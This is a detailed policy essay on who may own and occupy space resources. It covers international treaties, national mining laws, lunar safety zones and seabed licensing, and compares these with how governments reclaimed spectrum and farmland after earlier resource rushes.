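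The freedom to use space, granted by the Outer Space Treaty, would mean little if astronauts could not drink water they had melted from lunar ice. This is a good argument for letting people consume what they find, but a weaker one for letting them sell large quantities, which the treaty does not explicitly permit or forbid.

Negotiators tried to settle the matter in the Moon Agreement of 1979, which covers the Moon and every other body in the solar system except Earth. It declares these bodies and their natural resources the "common heritage of mankind" and forbids anyone to own resources "in place". Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) argues from the words "in place" that miners may own resources once they are out of the ground. But the parties to the agreement must create an international regime when mining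 is about to become feasible, and share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries.

Few countries joined the Moon Agreement. Investors could not know how much they would have to share, and the L5 Society, an American group that wanted to build settlements in space, campaigned against it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed. Most other countries had little reason to commit to rules for an industry that did not exist. Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords, a rival American-led agreement, in 2022 and withdrew from the Moon Agreement in January 2024, which left 17 parties.

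### Four laws compared

The United States passed the first national law on space mining. The section reproduced in GovInfo's *Asteroid resource and space resource rights* lets a US citizen who recovers a space resource commercially "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it. The right covers only resources "obtained", so finding a deposit gives no title. Congress also declared that it was not asserting sovereignty over any celestial body, but Durrani explains in a law journal note that commentators dispute whether the law violates Article I or Article II of the Outer Space Treaty.

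Another problem is that land could fit the law's definition of a space resource, as The Space Review points out. The law defines a space resource as "an abiotic resource in situ in outer space", including water and minerals, according to GovInfo's *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization*, and land is also non-living. The disclaimer of sovereignty makes it hard to claim a whole crater, but a company that melted lunar soil into a landing pad might say it had obtained the soil, which would make it the owner of a fixed piece of the surface.

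Article 1 of Luxembourg's *Law of July 20th 2017* (Luxembourg Space Agency, 2017) states that space resources "are capable of being owned", and Article 2 requires a written authorisation for each mission. The government had to amend an earlier draft after its Council of State advised against it, according to The Space Review's *Luxembourg's law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship*.

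The UAE's 2019 law left its cabinet to set the conditions for mining permits later. Japan's law is the most precise about how an operator claims resources. The operator must submit a plan giving the purpose, place, period and method of its work. If the government approves the plan, the operator owns whatever it extracts under the plan and takes possession of with the intent to own.

| Law | Who may apply | What a company can own | Priority or exclusive area |
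|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | US citizens and companies, and foreign companies they control | Resources it has obtained | None |
| Luxembourg, 2017 | Companies with a registered office in Luxembourg | Space resources, under a mission authorisation | None |
| UAE, 2019 | Emirati nationals and companies based in the UAE, among others | Resources covered by a permit to acquire and trade them | None in the law itself |
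| Japan, 2021 | Operators that control their spacecraft from Japan | Resources extracted under an approved plan | None, but the government publishes the plan |

An American bill of 2014 would have let an asteroid miner sue a rival for interfering with its work, and win if the miner had been there first. Congress left this right out of the 2015 law. The right would have been hard to enforce anyway against a company with no presence in the United States.

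Without priority, a company has little protection for what it spends on exploration. Suppose finding ice on the Moon costs $400 million, a mining base costs another $300 million, and the ice is worth $1 billion. A company working alone would make $300 million. If a rival waits for the discovery, builds a base nearby and takes half the ice, the rival makes $200 million and the discoverer loses $200 million. Each company would therefore rather wait for another to find ice and then rush to mine it, much as forty miners crowded around one man's tent-pole hole in California. Safety zones, areas where others are asked to coordinate before acting, might give the discoverer some of the protection these laws lack.

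Most of the remaining rules on mining declare it legal and leave the details to future regulations, according to *Moon mining is getting closer to reality*, an article reposted by Space4Peace. Pavlova and Klyuchnikova, in *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities*, argue that the four countries have in effect secured ownership for their own companies. That is true within each country's courts, but a Chinese or Russian court might not recognise an American company's title to lunar ice.

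### The Artemis Accords and their critics

In October 2020, all four countries were among the eight that founded the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies. In Section 10, signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some kinds of mining would break the treaty, for instance if a company permanently fenced off a deposit.

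Vietnam became the 78th signatory of the Artemis Accords in October 2026, according to NASA (2026). Several members of the Moon Agreement have also signed, including Australia and the Netherlands. These signatures lend considerable support to the American reading of Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, but they cannot bind the treaty's other parties. Neither China nor Russia has signed the Accords.

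Russia rejects the American reading. In May 2025, its diplomats told the UN in *Выступление делегации Российской Федерации по пункту 8* that they were particularly concerned about national laws legalising the appropriation of extracted minerals. They also objected to safety zones. They want the UN to treat resources as an inseparable part of outer space, which would make it much harder to argue that ice changes legal status when someone digs it up. They suggested considering an international body like the ITU or the authority that governs the deep seabed.

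China's delegation wants the UN to reaffirm the non-appropriation rule and work out how it applies to mining, but it did not say that extraction itself breaks the rule. It asked that rules for commercial mining not hinder scientific work, and called for limits on depleting resources. China plans to test the use of lunar materials with its Chang'e-8 mission around 2028 and later at a research station on the Moon, so a complete ban on extraction would interfere with its own plans.

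### The deep seabed

Governments have had this argument before, over metal-rich nodules on the floor of the Pacific. In the 1970s the United States held that mining them was a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, but most other countries disagreed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, made minerals beneath international waters the common heritage of mankind and placed them under the International Seabed Authority (ISA).

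The ISA's system of reserved areas sets aside seabed for countries that start mining later. A mining company from a rich country must propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into halves of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data. The ISA gives the company one half and keeps the other for developing countries or its own mining arm. Because the company does not know which half it will get, it has good reason to divide the area fairly.

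A developing country that lacks the money to mine the seabed can sponsor a private company. The Canadian firm The Metals Company gained exploration rights to reserved areas through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. These countries hoped to earn money from the seabed, as Tonga had from its orbital positions, but a foreign company gained control of much of what the International Seabed Authority had reserved for latecomers.

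The United States never joined the convention. Under its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) grants American companies exploration licences and mining permits for international waters. The Act disclaims sovereignty over the seabed, as the 2015 law does for celestial bodies, but unlike that law, it makes a licence exclusive against other Americans. NOAA ranks competing applications by the date they were filed in adequate form. It issued four exploration licences in 1984, but nobody has yet mined commercially under the Act.

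In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licensing. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days, for an area that included seabed where the company's Nauru-sponsored subsidiary held an ISA contract. In 2026 the American subsidiary filed a combined application for a licence and a mining permit, which NOAA published in August, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026).

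On 30 September, two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying a Metals Company exploration application without releasing studies of its likely effects, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). It was the first such certification since Trump took office. Earlier that month, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said that permits could come within months (Gleason, *US aims to issue deep-sea mining permits within months*, 2026). On 9 November, the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

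The United States can sell access to deep-sea minerals in its own waters. A company bid $6 million for the first federal leases to explore for them, which cover 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). That is about 19 cents an acre, which suggests the company was not counting on the minerals being there.

### Joining, objecting and racing

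West Germany, Britain, France and Japan soon responded to the 1980 Act with seabed laws of their own, and in 1984 eight Western countries agreed not to license overlapping sites. Negotiators revised the convention's mining rules in 1994, dropping a requirement that companies transfer technology. Most of the countries with their own seabed laws then joined the convention. The threat of a separate licensing system probably helped them get better terms, though metal prices had also fallen and the end of the Cold War had made governments friendlier to private business.

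The 2025 order drew more objections. China said it violated international law, and the ISA opened an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) criticises the United States for letting companies bypass UN protections. ISA members don't have to respect any right granted by an American permit, so the company could have trouble selling or processing its metals in their countries.

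The order also encouraged more companies to apply. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. says that NOAA found its application in "substantial compliance" with the rules, according to Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*. That finding secures the application's place in the queue. Several other applications are pending, but the rush to file has not yet produced a commercial mine.

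Other governments have mainly responded to the US space mining law by passing their own. Luxembourg did so within two years and tried to attract mining companies from abroad. The order of events suggests that governments were competing for companies, but the later laws could also reflect lobbying by firms already based in those countries. There is much less evidence that any of the four laws made companies try to mine sooner. Unlike the seabed Act, they do not give priority to earlier applicants, so a company gains little by applying early.

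### The UN draft

A working group of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is drafting principles for the use of space resources. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group's five-year plan ends in 2027, when the committee is due to consider the principles. The UN General Assembly could then adopt them as a resolution, which would be a nonbinding recommendation to governments.

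The dispute over ownership is largely about a sentence that the draft included as a possible addition in October 2025. It states that extraction is not inherently national appropriation, in nearly the same words as Section 10 of the Artemis Accords. Members had not agreed on it, and some wanted to make it subject to other principles. Space Renaissance International supports the sentence because investors want certainty.

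Members also disagreed about whether to limit the depletion of resources and create an international authority. Space Renaissance International accepts consultation over depletion but opposes the authority. Earlier that year, *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles*, by the working group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, used coloured text to show which proposals members had yet to discuss in detail.

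In April 2026, the chair told delegates that a consolidated draft would be ready by early September and that members would meet up to six more times before their next annual session, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Members hope to reach consensus by 2027. Because the committee works by consensus, Russia can block the sentence on extraction, and the United States can block a sentence that says the opposite. If members leave the question out to save the rest of the text, the four national laws will stay in force and the objections to them will remain.

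### What companies have mined so far

Only government missions have brought material back from the Moon and asteroids. They have returned less than 400 kg in total, nearly all of it from NASA's Apollo missions. Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, two American companies that promoted asteroid mining in the 2010s, ran short of money and passed to new owners in 2018 and 2019 without mining anything. Luxembourg lost about €12 million it had invested in Planetary Resources. In 2025 AstroForge, another American company, launched a probe to inspect an asteroid but lost contact with it soon afterwards.

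NASA tried to create a commercial precedent in 2020 by agreeing to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies. Its four contracts were worth $25,001 in total. A seller only had to scoop up some soil, photograph it and transfer ownership to NASA. The soil would stay on the Moon. The Japanese company ispace obtained the first licence under Japan's law for one of these sales, but its lander crashed in April 2023. A second ispace lander crashed in June 2025, carrying a small rover from Luxembourg that was due to collect soil for another contract.

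Interlune, an American start-up, has agreed to supply the US Department of Energy with three litres of lunar helium-3 by 2029. Helium-3 is a rare gas used in some very cold refrigerators. The company has yet to reach the Moon and extract the gas.

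## Scarce lunar sites and safety zones

None of the four national mining laws reserves a site on the Moon for whoever reaches it first. This matters because many of the most wanted sites are only a few kilometres across or smaller, even though the Moon has 38 million square kilometres of surface, about one and a half times the area of North America. Anyone who puts delicate or dangerous equipment on such a site can keep others out without claiming territory.

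### Light, ice and radio silence

The Moon's axis tilts by only 1.5 degrees, compared with 23.5 for the Earth, so at the poles the Sun stays close to the horizon all year. A few ridges and crater rims are high enough to be in sunlight almost constantly. Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016), in *The Peaks of Eternal Light*, put the total area of these peaks at about one square kilometre, or one part in 38 million of the Moon's surface. Equipment there has solar power nearly all the time, needs fewer heavy batteries and mostly avoids the cold of the two-week lunar night.

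Surveys of the Moon's south pole at a scale of 500 metres have found no permanently lit ground. The areas that get sunlight more than 70% of the time each cover only a few hundred square metres. But solar panels raised ten metres above the ground could get sunlight more than 90% of the time across a strip 200 metres by 500 metres.

Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan (2021) point out in *Concentrated Lunar Resources* that tall panels also block other people's light. When the Sun is 1.5 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre mast on flat ground casts a shadow about 380 metres long. The first tower on a ridge could therefore shade a later one several hundred metres away and cut its power.

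Some crater floors near the poles have had no direct sunlight for up to 3.5 billion years. These cold traps stay below −180°C, cold enough for surface ice to survive in a vacuum. They cover about 0.1% of the Moon, and the largest are 50 km across, so they are much less scarce than the lit ridges. But spacecraft have found signs of surface ice in only 3.5% of them. One highly uncertain estimate of the total is as much as a billion tonnes of water. The best site for a base would have a lit ridge for power beside a crater with ice.

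Astronomers want different places. The coldest spots, about a kilometre across and 25 to 50 degrees above absolute zero, would suit infrared telescopes. The far side of the Moon blocks radio noise from Earth, so a telescope there could pick up faint signals from the time before the first stars. To map those signals in fine detail, astronomers would have to spread antennas across about 200 km of smooth ground, and only six areas on the far side are large enough. One of them, Mare Moscoviense, also has an unusually high concentration of helium-3, the gas that Interlune hopes to sell. Mining machinery would probably produce enough radio interference to make the site useless for astronomy.

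### A wire on a ridge

The 2016 paper uses a simple radio telescope to show how someone could occupy a peak without claiming it. A country might want to study the Sun at radio wavelengths longer than ten metres, which the Earth's atmosphere blocks. From a lit ridge it could observe the Sun almost continuously, which would make changes in the signal much easier to analyse. The telescope could be a bare wire, but it would have to be at least 100 metres long to tell the direction of ten-metre waves to within about six degrees, so it would run along the top of a long, thin peak. A small rover could unspool the wire and hang it on posts.

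Any machine that came near would add electrical noise to the data and might knock over the posts, so the country could ask everyone else to stay away for as long as it kept observing. Since it would never claim sovereignty, it could say it was respecting the non-appropriation rule in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty.

It would rely mainly on two other articles. Article XII opens every station and piece of equipment on the Moon to visitors from other countries on a reciprocal basis, but visitors must give notice and avoid interfering with "normal operations". Article IX requires countries to show due regard for one another's activities. A country that expects another's project to cause "potentially harmful interference" may request consultation.

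Elvis and colleagues call the result "quasi-property". The legal argument for it has weaknesses. Article I guarantees free access to all areas and Article XII provides for visits, so other countries could ask the operator to pause its observations for a visit. Article IX gives both sides a right to be consulted but no veto, so a country that had planned to put solar panels on the ridge could object to the wire before it went up. But no court or agency has automatic authority to settle the dispute, and the wire would stay in place while the two sides argued.

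The science could also be a pretext. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not for scientific purposes and ordered it to stop. The ruling shows that outsiders can sometimes tell real research from a pretext. But Japan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and neither the United States nor China does so.

Solar panels could serve the same purpose as the wire. In a scenario from the 2021 paper, an operator places panels in a ring around a valuable site and joins them with cables on poles. A wheeled rover could not get in without damaging the power supply, but a rover with legs might step over the cables. China's next polar mission, Chang'e 7, is due to test legged movement and hopping, according to Xinhua's *Carrier rocket for China's Chang'e-7 lunar probe arrives at launch site* (2026), though its hopping probe is meant for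 exploring dark craters.

### How a safety zone works

Equipment on the Moon makes it dangerous for others to land nearby, even if its owner has no legal right to exclude them. A lander's exhaust blasts out dust and rock, with no air to slow them down. Apollo 12's engine blew away several tonnes of soil when it landed in 1969, and the finest particles escaped the Moon's gravity. NASA plans to keep its new rovers about 2 km away when astronauts land, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA outlines nearly $1 billion investment into initial Moon Base missions*. A circle with that radius covers 12.6 square kilometres, many times the combined area of the peaks. A latecomer could land outside the circle and send in a rover, but the rover could carry only a fraction of the lander's equipment.

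Under Section 11 of NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a signatory defines a safety zone covering the area where its normal operations, or an accident, could reasonably cause harmful interference. It has to base the size on accepted science and engineering, and explain its reasoning to any other signatory that asks. It should promptly notify the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General. Other signatories agree to give notice and coordinate before working inside the zone. The country should change the zone as its operations change and end it when they cease.

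The Accords set no maximum size for safety zones and provide no way to resolve disagreements. Al Falasi, a representative quoted in *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies and 'harmful interference'*, said that zones "could be small, could be big". NASA told the article's reporters that it had not approached China or Russia about joining the Accords. Signatories promise to coordinate with "any relevant actor", which would include China, but China has not promised to respect their zones.

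### Avoiding interference or occupying the ground

Supporters of safety zones see them as a practical way to carry out Article IX. The text of the Accords supports this view, because others should give notice and coordinate, but no provision lets the operator refuse them entry. Signatories also commit to respect free access to all areas. Critics, including Russia, fear that zones will amount to occupation in practice.

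Which side is right will depend on how countries draw the zones and how they respond when others ask to enter. A zone that protects people from landing exhaust would be the same size whether or not there was ice beneath it. If the boundary followed the edge of an ice deposit, or if the operator refused every request, the zone would look much more like a mining claim. A mine is the hardest case because the protected activity is removing the resource, so the zone could legitimately last until the ice was gone.

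Time limits do little to restrain a permanent base. A safety zone is temporary because it ends with the operation, but the operator decides when to stop and can replace worn-out equipment indefinitely. The partners in the International Space Station assert a 200-metre "keep out zone" around it, and crews have lived on board since 2000. The operator of a lunar base can do without title as long as it stays, whereas a homesteader needed title because he might want to sell the farm or move away.

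A nuclear reactor raises a further problem because it remains radioactive after it shuts down. Under Article VIII of the treaty, it would still belong to the country that put it there. If safe storage counts as an operation, the zone could outlast the reactor's working life by decades. According to *Reactors on the Moon, Rules Still on Earth* (Cerezo, 2026), the existing rules on lunar reactors are non-binding and do not cover decommissioning. The size of the zone is also uncertain, because under the Accords it includes the area an accident might affect, and the operator makes the first estimate of that area.

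### The reactor directive

The US government has already treated such a zone as a threat. In a directive dated 31 July 2025 and reproduced by NASA Watch, NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up work on a lunar reactor that would produce at least 100 kilowatts and be ready to launch by the end of 2029. China and Russia had announced plans for a joint reactor by the mid-2030s, and Duffy warned that the first country to install one "could potentially declare a keep-out zone" that would seriously hinder the American programme.

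Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Accords uses the term "keep-out zone". If a Chinese zone worked as the Accords say zones should, American crews would only have to give notice and coordinate. If it could keep American crews out, an American zone could keep other countries' crews out too. The warning therefore makes it harder for the United States to argue that its own zones would exclude nobody. Duffy also made this harder to argue that August when he said of the best part of the Moon, "We want to get there first and claim that for America", as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NASA, DOE solidify collaboration on a lunar surface reactor*.

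In 2026 NASA and the Department of Energy committed to having a reactor on the Moon by 2030 (Mogensen, *NASA Commits to Plan to Build a Nuclear Reactor on the Moon*). Each side fears a rival's safety zone, so it has a reason to install a reactor before it needs one, just as farmers moved west too early. But reactors could also ease the competition for sunlit ridges, because a base with a reactor doesn't need sunlight for power and can be built elsewhere.

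### The south pole in late 2026

NASA announced its base plan in March 2026. The primary site is the Shackleton Connecting Ridge, near the south pole, according to Astronomy. NASA has also chosen the ridge for the programme's first cargo lander, built by Blue Origin. In November NASA unveiled contracts worth up to $10 billion for launches and deliveries (Dinner, 2026, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*). NASA's *Moon Base* (2026) describes three phases: robotic exploration until 2029, early infrastructure until 2032 and a permanent outpost after that.

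China's Chang'e 7 was due to launch on 24 August 2026 to look for ice at Shackleton crater. Officials called off the launch the evening before, probably because of a typhoon, and postponed the mission until at least 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *China delays ambitious Chang'e 7 mission to find water on the moon*). The table shows the two countries' plans, drawn from Kovac, NASA, ANS and Fortune (2026). The date of Chang'e 8 comes from Mehta (2026), *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology*.

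| Target date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Artemis III crew practises docking in Earth orbit | Chang'e 7 launches, at the earliest |
| 2028 | Artemis IV lands two astronauts | |
| 2029 | Reactor ready to launch | Chang'e 8 lands near the south pole |
| 2030 | | First astronauts land, at the latest |
| 2031 | | Construction of a base with Russia begins |
| 2032 | Assembly of a permanent outpost begins | |
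| 2033–35 | | Reactor with Russia |

Other countries are heading for the same region. Mehta notes that Chang'e 7 and a joint Indian and Japanese rover mission are both aiming for about 89 degrees south, with several American landers and a European rover due within a few degrees. The landers may be less crowded than these latitudes suggest, because one degree of latitude on the Moon is about 30 km, so two landers at 89 degrees south could be 60 km apart, on opposite sides of the pole. Serious conflict is more likely over a single ridge, and both the Chinese and American plans leave little choice of ridges beside Shackleton.

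NASA may mark out some of this ground in 2028. It plans to send four drones, called MoonFall, to survey the south pole, then park them at the corners of what it calls a "perimeter". Reporters asked NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, whether this would be a safety zone. He mentioned respect for other countries' equipment but did not fully answer, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts* (2026). The drones won't be able to fly again once their fuel freezes in the lunar night, but they should still be able to wake up and transmit. They will work much like a miner's corner stakes if other countries have to keep away from them, but there is little to object to if they only help other spacecraft navigate.

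### Sharing, time limits and registers

For the peaks, the 2016 paper favours licences that expire or need regular renewal. A more ambitious version would compensate the countries left out, for example with money or the right to use another scarce site. Unlike the Accords, a licence would set an end date that did not depend on the operator. But somebody would have to issue the licences and remove equipment once the licences expired, and the major powers have given no agency that authority.

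Sharing a site could work without a new authority. The 2021 paper suggests common landing pads, which would reduce the dust and let people build closer together. Users could also share the electricity from one power station instead of dividing up the ridge. The group could enforce its rules by denying violators access to these facilities. That threat would be weak against a country that could afford its own pads and power, as the United States and China probably could. Dividing sites sensibly would be enough to settle some conflicts, for example by leaving dry cold traps to astronomers and most of the icy ones to miners.

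A register is the easiest remedy to start. The Open Lunar Foundation, a non-profit group, runs a database called the Lunar Ledger for sharing information about missions. Mehta's *Avoiding landgrabs on the Moon through physics and geology instead of politics* describes two open-source tools for sharing polar sites that the foundation has also supported. A register that only records where equipment is and what might damage it can help people avoid accidents without settling who has the better right to a site. Elvis and colleagues mention proposals for a register that would also grant priority, and suggest trying it at a single site first. If it ranked users by filing date, it would need strict conditions on use to prevent the kind of paper claims that clogged the queue for satellite orbits.

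*Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that some researchers want a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon because they fear irreversible damage. A moratorium would protect ice from mining but would not stop a country from using a telescope to hold a ridge. For such cases, the 2016 paper proposes that scientists judge whether an experiment's effect on others is proportionate to its purpose and whether its operator has taken reasonable steps to keep the site open. Their judgment would not be binding, but it would make it harder for a country to defend using an experiment as a pretext for holding a site.

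The 2021 paper argues for agreeing on rules early, while no country knows which sites will matter most or who will reach them. There is less uncertainty now that NASA has picked a ridge, but nobody yet knows which craters hold enough ice to be worth using. NASA's VIPER rover, due to launch in 2027, will map water near the south pole, and Chang'e 7 will look for it at Shackleton. Once the results are in, governments will have a much better idea of which rules would favour them.

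## Taking back and reallocating early claims

Governments could let countries take the best lunar sites and correct the result later. After earlier rushes, some governments bought claims back, some seized them, and others compensated the people who had lost the resource. Often this happened decades after the first claims, when the holders had much to lose.

### What makes a claim hard to reverse

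A bare plot might be worth $10,000 when a settler stakes it and $500,000 once it has a house, a well and a road. A government that wants it back must pay for these improvements or take them from whoever built them. In *City of Sherrill v Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that the Oneidas could not revive their sovereignty over land in New York by buying it back two centuries after their ancestors lost it. The court cited the long delay and how much other people had changed the area.

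The current holder may also have bought the claim in good faith. If the government had taken back WEAF's frequency a year after RCA bought it, RCA would have lost its $800,000, and AT&T, which had received the frequency free, would have kept the gain.

A resource with many holders is harder to buy back. Mobile networks need wide blocks of neighbouring frequencies, and *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) explains that any broadcaster inside a block could demand an exorbitant price to let a deal go ahead. If each of 20 holders has a 95% chance of agreeing to sell, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is 36%. With 50 holders, it is 8%. The Cato Institute notes that the same problem is familiar from land.

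Holders can also use their political influence to keep their claims. According to Brookings' *FCC incentive auction marks progress and pitfalls towards freeing wireless spectrum*, American regulators were afraid for decades to take spectrum back from television stations, which had powerful allies in Congress.

### Buying back television channels

In 2012 Congress let the FCC pay television stations to give up their channels. Mobile phone companies wanted these frequencies because the signals travel far and pass through walls. A station could refuse to sell, but the law guaranteed it only a channel with similar coverage, not necessarily the one it already had, so that it could not block a deal by refusing to move.

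The auction opened in March 2016. The FCC chose how much spectrum to clear and offered each station a high opening price, which the station could accept or decline to stay on the air. Before lowering an offer, the FCC's software checked whether the station would still fit into the remaining channels alongside the stations that had already declined. If it would fit, the FCC lowered the offer and the station chose again. Otherwise, the offer stayed the same and the station would sell at that price.

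Suppose a town has three stations, but only two channels will remain. Station A values its place on the air at $60 million, B at $30 million and C at $10 million. All three accept an opening offer of $100 million, and the offers then fall together. A drops out just below $60 million and B just below $30 million. They take the two remaining channels, so C no longer fits and sells for about $30 million.

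C would have accepted $10 million, but it had nothing to gain by pretending to want more. Milgrom and Segal, in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, show that in auctions of this kind a seller with a single licence does best to stay in until the offer falls below what the licence is worth to it. An owner of several stations, however, could gain by keeping one on the air, because that station could fill a remaining channel and stop the offers for the others from falling as far.

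Mobile companies then bid for the spectrum these sales would free. When their bids did not cover the cost, the FCC reduced its target and ran both halves again:

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations' total price | Mobile companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
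| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.8 billion |

Between the third and fourth stages, the clearing target fell by less than a quarter but the price fell by three-quarters, because the last few channels were by far the most expensive to clear.

According to the FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017), stations received $10.05 billion of the proceeds. The FCC set aside up to $1.75 billion for moving costs, and at least $7.3 billion went to reducing the federal deficit. Mobile companies and other bidders bought 70 of the 84 megahertz, and the rest became gaps between services and space for unlicensed devices. Cablefax reported that T-Mobile spent the most, at over $8 billion, followed by Dish at $6.2 billion.

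Viewers lost few of the 175 stations that sold spectrum. According to NHAB's *FCC Announces Auction Results and Sets TV Repack Deadlines* (2017), 133 planned to share another station's channel and 30 were moving to a lower band, which left about twelve to go dark. TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction* reports that another 957 stations that had sold nothing had to change channel. Congress later raised the moving budget to $2.75 billion, and the FCC (2026) returned $881 million of it unspent, so the moves cost roughly $1.9 billion.

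### Paying satellite companies to leave early

In 2020 the FCC decided to clear satellite companies out of the lower 300 megahertz of the C-band. It gave them until December 2025 but offered $9.7 billion if they finished two years sooner. Intelsat qualified for $4.87 billion of this and SES for $3.97 billion, according to Forrester's *FCC issues C-band order* (2020). The winning bidders for the spectrum had to pay these incentives on top of their bids, as well as relocation costs, which SpaceNews put at up to $5.2 billion. Intelsat and SES finished in August 2023, by which time the auction had raised a record $80.9 billion, according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat and SES Complete C-Band Spectrum Clearing* (2023).

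The FCC is now doing the same with another 160 megahertz. *FCC explains C-band incentives* (Advanced Television, 2026) puts the new payments for clearing on schedule at $6.3 billion. SES, which has since bought Intelsat, will get 89% of that. Bidding starts on 27 April 2027 (SatNews, *FCC Sets April 27, 2027 Start Date for Upper C-Band Auction*, 2026), and buyers can begin service in the largest markets in December 2030 (Forrester, *FCC*, 2026).

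The incentive payment for clearing frequencies has risen from about $32 million to $39 million per megahertz. A company that expects another payment for leaving has a reason to keep frequencies it barely uses.

### Paying for what had been free

Television stations had received their licences free, or bought them from someone who had, and those that sold in the auction received an average of $57 million each. One station in the Chicago market got $304 million. HuffPost's *Too High a Price for America’s Next Generation TV System* counts the proceeds among several government "giveaways" to licence holders, and PolicyTracker asked why a station should get such a windfall because of where it happened to be. The Treasury ended up with more than a third of the winning bids, which was less than the stations got but more than the crumbs The American Prospect had warned taxpayers to expect after the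 first stage failed in August 2016.

In a paper for Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre in Colorado, Goodman describes a non-monetary loss. Free licences came with duties to serve local communities, and she argues that the auction let broadcasters "cash out" of this bargain. She sets aside the question of a windfall, partly because she thinks the outcome was politically necessary.

Defenders reply that the alternative was delay. The government had a good legal argument for refusing to renew the temporary licences, but a long fight with every broadcaster in the country would have kept mobile companies and their customers waiting.

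The C-band payments provide a rough test of this defence. Ajit Pai, then FCC chairman, argued that $1 billion would have been "far below the value to wireless companies" of getting the frequencies early, according to Advanced Television's *C-band clearance on schedule* (2021). A two-year delay would reduce the value of $80.9 billion of licences by about $7.5 billion at 5% interest, or about $10 billion at 7%. The satellite companies also cleared some frequencies by the end of 2021, which added to the value of the faster clearance. So $9.7 billion was a plausible price for the extra speed, but it may have given the satellite companies most of the gain. In the television auction, the FCC found out how little stations would accept by lowering its offers, but it set the C-band price itself, so nobody knows whether a few billion dollars less would have been enough.

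### Seizing farms in Zimbabwe

In 1890 Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company sent an armed column into what is now Zimbabwe. The company had promised each of the roughly 200 pioneers a farm of about 3,000 acres and fifteen gold claims. King Lobengula of the Ndebele had signed a concession for minerals but not for farmland, and nobody had asked the Shona communities who lived where most of the pioneers settled. The pioneers found less gold than they had hoped, and many sold their land rights to speculators. When the company invaded Lobengula's kingdom in 1893, it offered its volunteers 6,000 acres and twenty gold claims each.

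A 1930 law barred Africans from owning land in about half of what is now Zimbabwe. At independence in 1980, about 4,000 white commercial farmers still controlled nearly half the productive farmland, according to The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026).

The independence settlement largely limited the new government to buying land from willing sellers for ten years. By the late 1990s the government had resettled about 71,000 families, against a target of 162,000. Britain had helped pay for the purchases but in 1997 denied any special responsibility for the cost. Many white farmers had bought their land after independence, often with a certificate stating that the government did not want the farm.

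In February 2000, Zimbabwe's voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take farms without paying for the land. Within weeks, war veterans and other supporters of President Robert Mugabe were occupying farms, often violently, and the government turned the occupations into an official programme. Hundreds of thousands of farm workers lost their jobs, and many lost their homes. About 170,000 households received land, most of them small farmers, although politicians and army officers took some of the best farms. In 2005 the government took ownership of the seized land and barred former owners from challenging this in court.

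Tobacco sales fell from about 237 million kilograms in 2000 to 49 million in 2008, and maize and wheat harvests also fell sharply. The economist Craig Richardson blames the loss of secure title, which had let farmers borrow against their land, and argues that drought cannot explain the collapse. Other researchers give more weight to drought, hyperinflation and shortages of credit and fertiliser. The effects of these factors are hard to separate from those of the seizures, which helped cause the economic crisis.

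Ian Scoones and colleagues studied 400 households on redistributed land in Masvingo province and found that many were investing in their farms and roughly half were doing well, which is evidence against the belief that the new farmers all failed. But Masvingo is mostly dry cattle country, so the study is a poor guide to what happened on the highly mechanised grain and tobacco farms around Harare. Tobacco sales did not pass their 2000 level until 2018, but small farmers were then growing much of the crop, so small farms could evidently replace the large ones in tobacco.

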